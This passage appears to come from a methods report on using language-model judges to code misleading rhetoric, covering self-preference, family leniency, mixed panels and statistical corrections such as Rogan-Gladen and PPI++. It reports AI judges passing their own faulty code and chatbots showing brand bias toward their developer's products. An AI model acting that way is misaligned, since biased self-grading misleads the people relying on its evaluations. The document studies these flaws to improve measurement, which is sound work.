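Most of this research asks models to score answers or choose between two. Identifying a misleading tactic is a narrower task, so a model's overall preference for a text should have less influence, but Pombal and colleagues found that narrow criteria do not eliminate this leniency.

Pombal and colleagues had 12 models write answers and then judge whether their own and each other's answers met specific criteria. One test, IFEval, uses instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". In another, LiveCodeBench, the criterion is whether code passes a given test. HealthBench covers medical conversations, and people wrote its criteria, some of which are subjective. For each judge, the researchers calculated how often it was too generous to its own answers and to those of models from other families. The table shows selected results that illustrate the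 range.

| Judge | Test | Too generous to its own answers | Too generous to unrelated models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-5 | HealthBench | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 |
| Qwen 3 235B | IFEval | 80.0% | 61.7% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HealthBench | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | HealthBench | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 |

The ratio of 20 for GPT-5 partly reflects its skill at programming. It failed few tests, and its mistakes were harder to spot than those of weaker models. But on tests that GPT-5 and another strong model both failed, it was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own code. A likely reason is that the misunderstanding that produced the faulty code also affected the verdict. This counts as leniency in the statistics, whether or not the judge tends to favour itself.

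HealthBench is a better guide to rhetoric because it includes subjective criteria, and some of its criteria describe faults, such as being "overly verbose". Deciding whether an answer has such a fault is very similar to deciding whether a text uses a misleading tactic, and a judge that is too generous will miss the fault. These negative criteria slightly increased self-preference, multiplying the odds that a judge was too generous to itself by a further 1.08. The effect was larger for some subjects, including emergency referrals, where the odds roughly doubled.

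HealthBench has no answer key, so the reference was a majority vote of five models from different families. Compared with this vote, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of four to five points out of 100, though it may have been right in some of the cases where it disagreed with the vote. But a reference panel that includes a model from the judge's family can hide leniency. When Pombal and colleagues removed OpenAI's model from the panel, the ratio for GPT-OSS-120B rose from 1.00 to 1.26.

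The only direct evidence on tactics comes from Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*. They gave 660 prompts to 14 models from five developers and had three LLM coders, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, check every reply for six manipulative patterns. One of these is brand bias, in which a chatbot makes its own developer's products look better than competitors'. The coders largely agreed on how the model families compared, but the Gemini coder found less brand bias in the Gemini models than the other two did.

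Three coders and six patterns give 18 such comparisons, so one or two could look suspicious by chance. Brand bias is also a special case, because a Gemini coder may have learned the same favourable claims about Gemini as the chatbot and so judge them accurate. That would not make it lenient when a chatbot palters about a laptop battery.

The coders also differed greatly in general strictness. Kran and colleagues had people label a sample of the conversations, and the published agreement figures imply that people found brand bias in about 14% of them. The Claude coder found it in about 14%, the Gemini coder in 19% and the GPT-4o coder in 32%. A fair test of family leniency has to remove these differences:

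family leniency = (other coders' rate − coder's rate, on its own family) − (other coders' rate − coder's rate, on other families)

If the Gemini coder marked 5 points less than the other coders on every model family, its measured leniency toward its own family would be zero. If it marked 12 points less on Gemini models and 5 points less on the other families, its measured leniency would be 7 points.

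Even this measure can mislead when some coders are more accurate than others. Suppose one coder has a Youden index of 0.9 and the others have 0.6. The first coder's own family uses a tactic in 10% of answers, while other families use it in 40%. The first coder will report a gap of 27 points and the others a gap of 18. It will appear nine points lenient toward its own family, although its error rates are the same for every model it codes. Distinguishing favouritism from a difference in accuracy requires reference labels for each family.

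### How much leniency it takes to reverse a ranking

If a model judges text from its own family leniently, its error rate differs between the models being compared. This is differential error, and even a small amount can reverse a close comparison. For example, if a coder from model A's developer misses a larger share of A's weasel words than of B's, A can appear to use fewer than B when it actually uses more.

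| | Model A (coder's family) | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 30% | 28% |
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Apparent prevalence | 28.1% | 29.6% |

Model A uses weasel words more often than the other model, but appears to use them less often in the coder's results. This reversal could happen if the coder's sensitivity were just over five points lower on Model A's text.

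On HealthBench, GPT-5 overrated itself by 2.9 points more than it overrated unrelated models. If a coder's miss rate for weasel words were 2.9 points higher on its own family's text, the measured difference between models would shift by 0.9 points at a true prevalence of 30%, enough to reverse a true difference of about one point. A 36-point gap, like GPT-5's on LiveCodeBench, would shift it by almost 11 points. Tactic coding is closer to judging by subjective criteria, so the evidence from those criteria suggests that family leniency is probably a concern mainly when the models being compared have similar rates.

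A coder could also be lenient by making fewer false marks on its own family's text, which matters more when a tactic is rare. Pombal and colleagues report ratios only for undeserved passes, so those ratios don't measure this effect.

The direction of a result can sometimes rule out leniency as its explanation. Liang and colleagues used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, as their coder, and it found weasel words far more often in political answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini than in those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Leniency toward OpenAI's models would have narrowed that gap.

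### Panels drawn from several families

A common precaution is to combine coders from different developers. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining their labels. Suppose three coders each catch 85% of the texts that contain a tactic, but one catches only 70% when the text comes from its own family. If the coders err independently, the panel catches the following shares.

| Rule | Text from an unrelated family | Text from one coder's family | Gap (points) |
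|---|---|---|---|
| The lenient coder alone | 85.0% | 70.0% | 15.0 |
| Average of the three coders' percentages | 85.0% | 80.0% | 5.0 |
| At least two of three must mark it | 93.9% | 90.1% | 3.8 |
| All three must mark it | 61.4% | 50.6% | 10.8 |

A majority vote removes about three-quarters of the leniency. A unanimity rule, such as the one Salvi and colleagues used for chatbots that promoted e-books, preserves most of it because any one coder can prevent a text from being marked as misleading.

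Panels can also put models at a disadvantage if their developer has no coder on the panel. If three coders from different families are equally lenient toward their own, a majority vote treats those families alike but flags more of the text from a fourth developer's models. *DarkBench* had coders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but none from Meta or Mistral, whose models had some of the highest average rates of manipulative patterns. Leniency may have contributed a little to this, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had a coder from its own family, scored as high as any model.

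In the study by Awuni and colleagues, changing the judges on the panel often changed the winner. Panels with one judge from the same family as a candidate reached a different result from the balanced four-family panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Not all of these differences were due to favouritism. A panel containing only the Gemma judge differed in 58.3% of comparisons, mostly because that judge tended to choose whichever answer came first.

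Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five judges from five families. On LiveCodeBench, it reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to 4.2. GPT-5's vote alone cannot explain the remaining excess, because a majority needs three votes, so at least two judges from other developers must have passed the same faulty code each time. The same panel was less than half as likely to pass failures by Gemma 3 27B as those by models from other families. A panel can therefore favour a capable model whose mistakes are hard to spot, even if no judge favours its own family.

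Shared errors also make a panel of judges less informative than the same number of independent judges. On a small set of IFEval criteria that every model had failed, the five judges' verdicts had an alpha of 0.31. The correct verdict was always "failed", so agreement beyond chance meant that the judges tended to wrongly pass the same items. When errors are this correlated, averaging five judges reduces random error only about as much as averaging 2.2 independent ones.

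More reasoning before the verdict does not reliably reduce self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that it reduced the harmful kind, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects after subtracting the preference for other models' mistakes. When Pombal and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort from its default setting to high, its accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%. Its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63, though both ratios have wide margins of error.

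## Correcting prevalence figures with a human-labelled sample

Clearer codebooks, background facts and mixed panels can make a coder more accurate, but some errors will remain. A researcher who knows how often they occur can run the misclassification equation backwards, from the coder's percentage to the true one. Collecting the terms that contain the true prevalence gives

apparent prevalence = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true prevalence

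and solving for the true prevalence gives

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests, corrects an apparent prevalence for the coder's sensitivity and specificity. For a coder with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.92, an apparent prevalence of 11.85% becomes (0.1185 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.0385 / 0.77 = 5%, the true prevalence.

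In practice, nobody knows the error rates exactly. Suppose human labellers judge that 100 answers contain no weasel words, and the coder leaves 92 of them unmarked. The standard 95% confidence interval for the coder's specificity runs from 0.867 to 0.973.

| Specificity used in the correction | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.867 | −2.0% |
| 0.920 | 5.0% |
| 0.973 | 11.1% |

A negative estimate means the coder marked fewer texts than the assumed false-positive rate alone would produce. So after checking 100 answers by hand, the researcher can say only that the true prevalence is between zero and about 11%.

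A one-point error in specificity moves the corrected figure by (1 − true prevalence) / Youden index, or 1.2 points here. The same error in sensitivity moves it by true prevalence / Youden index, or 0.06 points. People would have to check roughly 1,100 answers that don't contain the tactic to limit the corrected figure's uncertainty from specificity to about two points either way.

A correction can also make a good figure worse. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Matthias Greiner in which the corrected estimate had a larger average error than the uncorrected one. This can happen near the crossover point, where false marks and missed cases cancel out. At a true prevalence of 40%, the same coder's uncorrected figure is 38.8%, or 1.2 points too low. The corrected figure would typically be off by about 2.8 points if the error rates were estimated from 100 texts of each kind.

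The margin of error has to reflect the uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the coder's percentage. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), which corrects classifiers used in drug discovery, recommends a bootstrap that repeatedly draws new samples with replacement from both the target data and the validation labels and recomputes the corrected figure each time. It advises against discarding draws in which the classifier does no better than chance, and warns that the interval may be too wide to be informative when the classifier is weak.

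*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had this problem when it used a language model to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected figures fell below zero. The study kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

### A correction that changed a finding

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, wanted to know how often two reviewers of the same scientific paper make the same criticism. This meant comparing about 65,000 pairs of criticisms, so they used GPT-5.4. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it correctly identified 61 of 70 matching pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 non-matching pairs (a specificity of 0.968).

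| Who wrote the two criticisms | Marked as matching | After correction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0–7.7% |
| A human and an AI model | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3–9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2–25.4% |

The correction nearly halved the overlap rate for human reviewers and left the rate for AI reviewers almost unchanged. AI reviewers overlapped about 3.5 times as often as human reviewers before the correction and about six times as often after it. That change depends heavily on three false marks among 94 pairs. If the true specificity were 0.94 instead of 0.968, false marks could account for all of the apparent overlap between human reviewers, which is why the interval includes zero.

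The validation pairs also differed from the target pairs. None of them paired two human criticisms, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume the judge's error rates would carry over to such pairs. The non-matching validation pairs were probably harder than usual. In 27 of the 94, both criticisms concerned the same part of the paper but made different points, whereas such pairs make up only about 9% of the human pairs that GPT-5.4 rejected. If all three false marks fell on these 27 pairs, the judge's specificity on human pairs would be about 0.99, the corrected human figure would be about 5.9%, and the ratio would return to roughly 3.6.

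For a rare tactic, even a small mismatch between validation and target texts can make the corrected prevalence badly wrong. Suppose the weasel-word coder has a specificity of 0.92 on the validation texts but 0.96 on the target texts. A true prevalence of 5% then appears as 8.05%, and the correction reduces it to 0.1%. If the specificity on the target texts is instead 0.88, the same correction gives 9.9%.

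### Prediction-powered inference

A second approach, prediction-powered inference (PPI), combines a few human labels with many machine labels, without estimating the coder's error rates. People label a random sample of the target texts. The researcher calculates how far the coder's percentage exceeds theirs on that sample, then subtracts the difference from the coder's percentage for the remaining texts. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists the evaluation of language models among PPI's main uses.

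Suppose the coder labels 10,400 answers and people label a random 400 of them.

| In the sample of 400 | People find weasel words | People find none |
|---|---|---|
| Coder marks the answer | 20 | 32 |
| Coder leaves it unmarked | 4 | 344 |

1. The coder marks 52 of the 400 answers (13.0%), and people find weasel words in 24 (6.0%), so the excess is 7.0 points.
2. The coder marks 11.85% of the other 10,000 answers.
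3. The PPI estimate is 11.85% − 7.0 points, or about 4.9%.

The same estimate equals the human percentage plus an adjustment for an unrepresentative sample: 6.0% + (11.85% − 13.0%). The coder's rate was 1.15 percentage points higher in the sample than elsewhere, so the sample probably contains too many cases of misleading rhetoric, and PPI lowers the human percentage by the full 1.15 points.

That is too much, because most of this coder's marks are false. In the sample, 38.5% of marked answers contain weasel words, compared with 1.1% of unmarked ones, so an extra mark is evidence of only about 0.37 of an extra case. PPI++, a refinement of PPI, multiplies the adjustment by a number λ (lambda):

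estimate = human percentage in the sample + λ × (coder's percentage elsewhere − coder's percentage in the sample)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for yes-or-no labels the best λ is the difference between those two shares, multiplied by the fraction of texts that people did not label. Here λ is 0.373 × 10,000 / 10,400 = 0.36, so the estimate is 6.0% − 0.36 × 1.15 points, or 5.6%.

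One sample cannot show which method is best, because each estimate depends partly on chance. Chen and colleagues' formulas give the margin of error to expect over many such samples, assuming a true prevalence of 5%.

| Method | Estimate from this sample | Expected 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.0% | ±2.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.5% | ±3.6 |
| PPI | 4.9% | ±2.8 |
| PPI++ | 5.6% | ±1.8 |

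Two of the three corrections do worse than using the human labels alone, and PPI++ does only slightly better. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) measures such gains as an effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a coder. In this example, PPI++ raises the effective sample size from 400 to about 540, so labelling 10,000 answers by machine saves the researcher about 140 human labels. At a true prevalence of 40%, the same coder would raise it to about 940. Language model coders therefore save the least human work on rare tactics. The usual margins of error are also less reliable when the sample is small, and bootstrap methods are an alternative.

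Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that PPI is algebraically identical to an estimator that survey statisticians described in 1976, and that PPI++ corresponds to their regression estimator. Researchers can therefore use existing survey theory to decide how many texts to sample from each group.

Design-based supervised learning applies a similar idea to individual texts, so the results can be used in a regression as well as an average. Every text starts with a machine label, or a prediction based on it. If people also labelled the text, the method adds the human label minus the machine label, divided by the probability of selecting that text. Suppose the researcher selected one text in ten for human labelling, and people found that the coder had wrongly marked one of the selected texts as misleading. That text's adjusted label is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −9. This makes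 no sense for a single text, but about nine similar false marks remain among the unchecked texts, each still labelled 1, so the ten labels add up to zero, the correct total. The selection probabilities may differ between texts as long as the researcher knows them and none is zero.

### How the corrections compare

Chen and colleagues simulated sets of 2,000 texts, with human labels for 1%, 5% or 10% of them and coders whose sensitivity and specificity were between 0.6 and 0.8. The corrections removed nearly all the bias, except that Rogan-Gladen remained noticeably biased with only 20 human labels. Where sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than PPI intervals. When both rates were 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals, because Rogan-Gladen divides by the Youden index, which was only 0.2.

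They also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicted which answer people had preferred, and the researchers used a random tenth of the votes for the correction. Over 1,000 random splits, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate in some comparisons. The corrected intervals did so at about the intended rate or more often, but their widths differed greatly:

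- **PPI++:** 27 to 30 percentage points
- **PPI:** 35 to 44 points
- **Rogan-Gladen:** 76 to 96 points, which covers most of the possible range

The judges performed poorly, with Youden indices of 0.14 to 0.46. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals at most 26 points wide, so the judges apparently saved no human work. The experiment is good evidence that PPI++ is safer than Rogan-Gladen when the judge is weak, but not that a weak judge is worth using.

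These results concern single percentages. In comparisons between groups, as Baumann and colleagues found, corrections can also hide real differences.

### Reusing one sample for several models

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the coder's error rates, so it seems possible to estimate them by hand-labelling one AI model's answers and reuse them for every other model. Lee and colleagues showed that this works even if the models use a tactic at different rates, provided the coder's error rates stay the same across models. PPI++, by contrast, generally requires a separate human-labelled sample for each model.

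Subtracting one corrected figure from another shows the danger in reusing the rates. The specificity terms cancel, which leaves

corrected difference = apparent difference / Youden index

If differential error has made the wrong model look worse, a shared correction enlarges the mistake, because it divides the difference between the models by a positive number less than 1, which widens the difference without changing its sign. Subtracting one pooled PPI excess from both models' percentages doesn't help either, because it leaves the difference unchanged.

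One example is Fiedler's biology test, in which the judges' raw grades reversed the order of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The figures below are for Mistral Large, one of the two judges.

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Uncorrected grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared sample | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate samples | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
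| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction divided the raw difference by 0.38, the judge's Youden index for Qwen, although its index for Gemma was only 0.09. Using separate human-labelled samples for the two models removed the confidently wrong result, but the Rogan-Gladen interval was then too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but estimated it at three times its true size, and its interval excluded the true value. PPI++ is unbiased over many random samples, so an unrepresentative sample may partly explain this error.

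Fiedler recommends checking whether the judge's Youden index differs between models before sharing a sample between them. This check can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out. In mathematics, the difference was not statistically significant for either judge and the two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction with Mistral Large put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The check also requires labels for every model, which offsets part of the labelling effort saved by sharing.

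### A coder that marks nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated pass/fail quality check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them, such as mistakes in handling a customer's confirmation of an order.

If the apparent prevalence is zero, the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is specificity − 1, which cannot be positive. The corrected prevalence is therefore zero or less for any gate that does better than chance, whatever its sensitivity. If the gate also flags nothing in the validation sample, its measured sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so the formula becomes 0 / 0. PPI still gives an estimate, but it is just the percentage of the sample that humans labelled positive.

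Zhang and colleagues also illustrate how large the correction could be. If a gate flagged 10% of conversations as defective and caught about a fifth of the defective ones, the true share would be between 29% and 56%, depending on the gate's specificity. This is only a rough illustration, as they acknowledge. Nobody had measured the specificity, and the sensitivity of about a fifth was the share of recurring types of defect that the gate caught, whereas the formula needs the share of defective conversations that it caught.

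The gate reported no failures mostly because it did not use the language model's notes or scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a fixed rule. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed none of them. A researcher who finds that a tactic never occurs should therefore read some of the coder's raw replies before concluding anything about the texts, since the script that extracts the labels may be discarding them.

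Human reviewers can also undercount. When two people independently reviewed 80 of the agent's conversations, one flagged 15 and the other nine, including eight that both flagged. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one of them had missed a genuine defect. Correcting a prevalence figure with such labels would carry these omissions into the result.

### Tactics without an agreed label

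Nakamura and colleagues would report a range to account for texts with more than one defensible label, using what they call ambiguity-aware bounds. The researcher counts every ambiguous text as "absent" to get the lowest defensible percentage, and as "present" to get the highest.

Suppose a coder checks ten answers for weasel words, and a reviewer decides which answers have more than one defensible label.

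| Answers | Coder's label | More than one defensible label? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Present | No |
| 3 | Present | Yes |
| 4 and 5 | Absent | Yes |
| 6 to 10 | Absent | No |

The coder's own percentage is 30%. Only answers 1 and 2 clearly contain weasel words, so the lower bound is 20%. Adding the three ambiguous answers gives an upper bound of 50%. In general,

lower bound = share of texts that are unambiguous and marked "present"

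upper bound = lower bound + share of texts that are ambiguous

Nobody can review 10,000 answers this way, so Nakamura and colleagues first guess which answers are ambiguous from disagreement among several language models, then correct the guess with a random sample of human reviews. The correction has the same form as design-based supervised learning. Suppose the models disagree about answers 3, 4 and 6, which each get a provisional score of 1. The reviewer checks a random half of the ten answers, in this case 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9.

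- Answer 5 is ambiguous although the models agreed, so its score becomes 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.5 = 2.
- Answer 6 is clear although the models disagreed, so its score becomes 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.5 = −1.
- Answers 3 and 4 keep a score of 1, and the rest keep 0.

The scores add up to 3, the true number of ambiguous answers. Another random half could give a different total, but the totals average 3 over all possible halves.

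The basic version assumes that the coder is right about every unambiguous text, though Nakamura and colleagues relax this in an appendix. This is a strong assumption for a rare tactic, because false positives on unambiguous texts can inflate both bounds. A researcher could avoid it by having people sort a random sample into "present", "absent" and "either", then applying PPI++ twice, counting "either" as absent the first time and as present the second.

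Nakamura and colleagues advise reviewers to treat doubtful cases as ambiguous, because missing an ambiguous text can make the bounds too narrow, while wrongly calling a text ambiguous only widens them. If half of all answers are ambiguous, the range will be at least 50 percentage points wide. A range that wide may be useless, but it fairly reflects what such a codebook can measure.

### Random and enriched samples

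A random validation sample represents the whole collection, but it contains few examples of a rare tactic. Many researchers therefore enrich the sample with texts that the coder has marked as containing it. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of sample in *The As-If Machine* and reported the results separately, so readers can see the effect of enrichment.

Participants in one study either wrote stories with an AI system about how a policy risk could affect their own lives or read a prepared story, and then commented on the experience. GPT-4.1-mini coded the comments for signs that a participant's attitude was settled beforehand, and found them in 10.3% of comments. Two people then labelled 200 comments without seeing the model's labels. Half were a random sample, and the other half were 55 comments flagged using a draft of the prompt and 45 that were not.

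Readers can use the published counts to calculate the coder's error rates against each person's labels and the resulting Rogan-Gladen estimates.

| Reference labels and sample | Kappa with the coder | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A, all 200 | 0.91 | 58 of 63 (92%) | 134 of 137 (98%) | 9.0% |
| Rater A, random 100 | 0.71 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 88 of 91 (97%) | 9.4% |
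| Rater B, all 200 | 0.80 | 53 of 62 (85%) | 130 of 138 (94%) | 5.7% |
| Rater B, random 100 | 0.66 | 8 of 13 (62%) | 85 of 87 (98%) | 13.5% |

Leaving out the enriched comments more than doubles the corrected prevalence based on Rater B's labels. Enrichment probably made the coder look more sensitive than it is, because a similar coder had already found most of the added cases. Cases that the coder tends to miss were unlikely to enter the sample except by chance. As Ashkinaze and colleagues note, part of the fall in kappa is due to rarity, but rarity doesn't explain a fall in sensitivity. The random sample gives an imprecise estimate, since finding eight of 13 cases is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from about 32% to 86%.

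Weighting lets a researcher enrich a sample without this distortion. Suppose the coder marks 1,185 of 10,000 answers. People label 200 of the marked answers and 200 of the 8,815 unmarked ones, each chosen at random, and find weasel words in 72 of the first group and two of the second. The unweighted share is 74 out of 400, or 18.5%, which is far too high because the sample contains too many marked answers. Scaling each group to its real size gives

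(72 / 200 × 1,185 + 2 / 200 × 8,815) / 10,000 = 5.1%

For the coder in this example, the 95% margin would be about ±1.4 points, compared with ±1.8 for PPI++ with a random sample of the same size. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unmarked answers. Each one in the sample represents 44 others, so one more missed case would raise the estimate by 0.44 points.

It is therefore a mistake to check only a few unmarked texts. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) drew 32 replies from each of three groups that its judge had coded for uncommon behaviours, and only 15 from all the rest. This design can test how well the judge recognises those behaviours, and the study warns that its agreement figures come from an enriched sample. But even if the judge had coded all of those 15 correctly, its error rate among the rest could be as high as 18%.

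### Keeping the human labels independent

Human coders should work without seeing the machine's label. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict on the labelling form and acknowledges that this pulls human labels towards the judge. That makes the automated coder look more accurate and shrinks any correction. In the chatbot study, the human coder couldn't see the judge's codes or which chatbot had written the reply. Hiding the chatbot's name matters especially for comparisons between chatbots, because a person who expects one to mislead more may label its answers more strictly.

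The human coders should also not be the people who wrote the prompt. In the study by Ashkinaze and colleagues, Rater A had turned the codebook into the model's prompt, and the model agreed more closely with Rater A than with Rater B in both samples, though the gap on the random comments was small enough to be chance. Rater B had helped to write the codebook and had discussed 60 practice comments with Rater A, so a person who had only the written codebook might well have agreed less with both raters.

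Researchers cannot measure a prompt's errors on the texts they used to improve it, because they will have already fixed the mistakes those texts revealed. Ashkinaze and colleagues kept their practice comments out of the validation sample and froze the prompt before the human coding began. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health advice that language models give, assigned each of 300 responses to two of its eight coders. The researchers used the first 100 responses as a checkpoint and held back the other 200 until they had evaluated that checkpoint. They compared the human codes for those 200 with the judge's codes only once.
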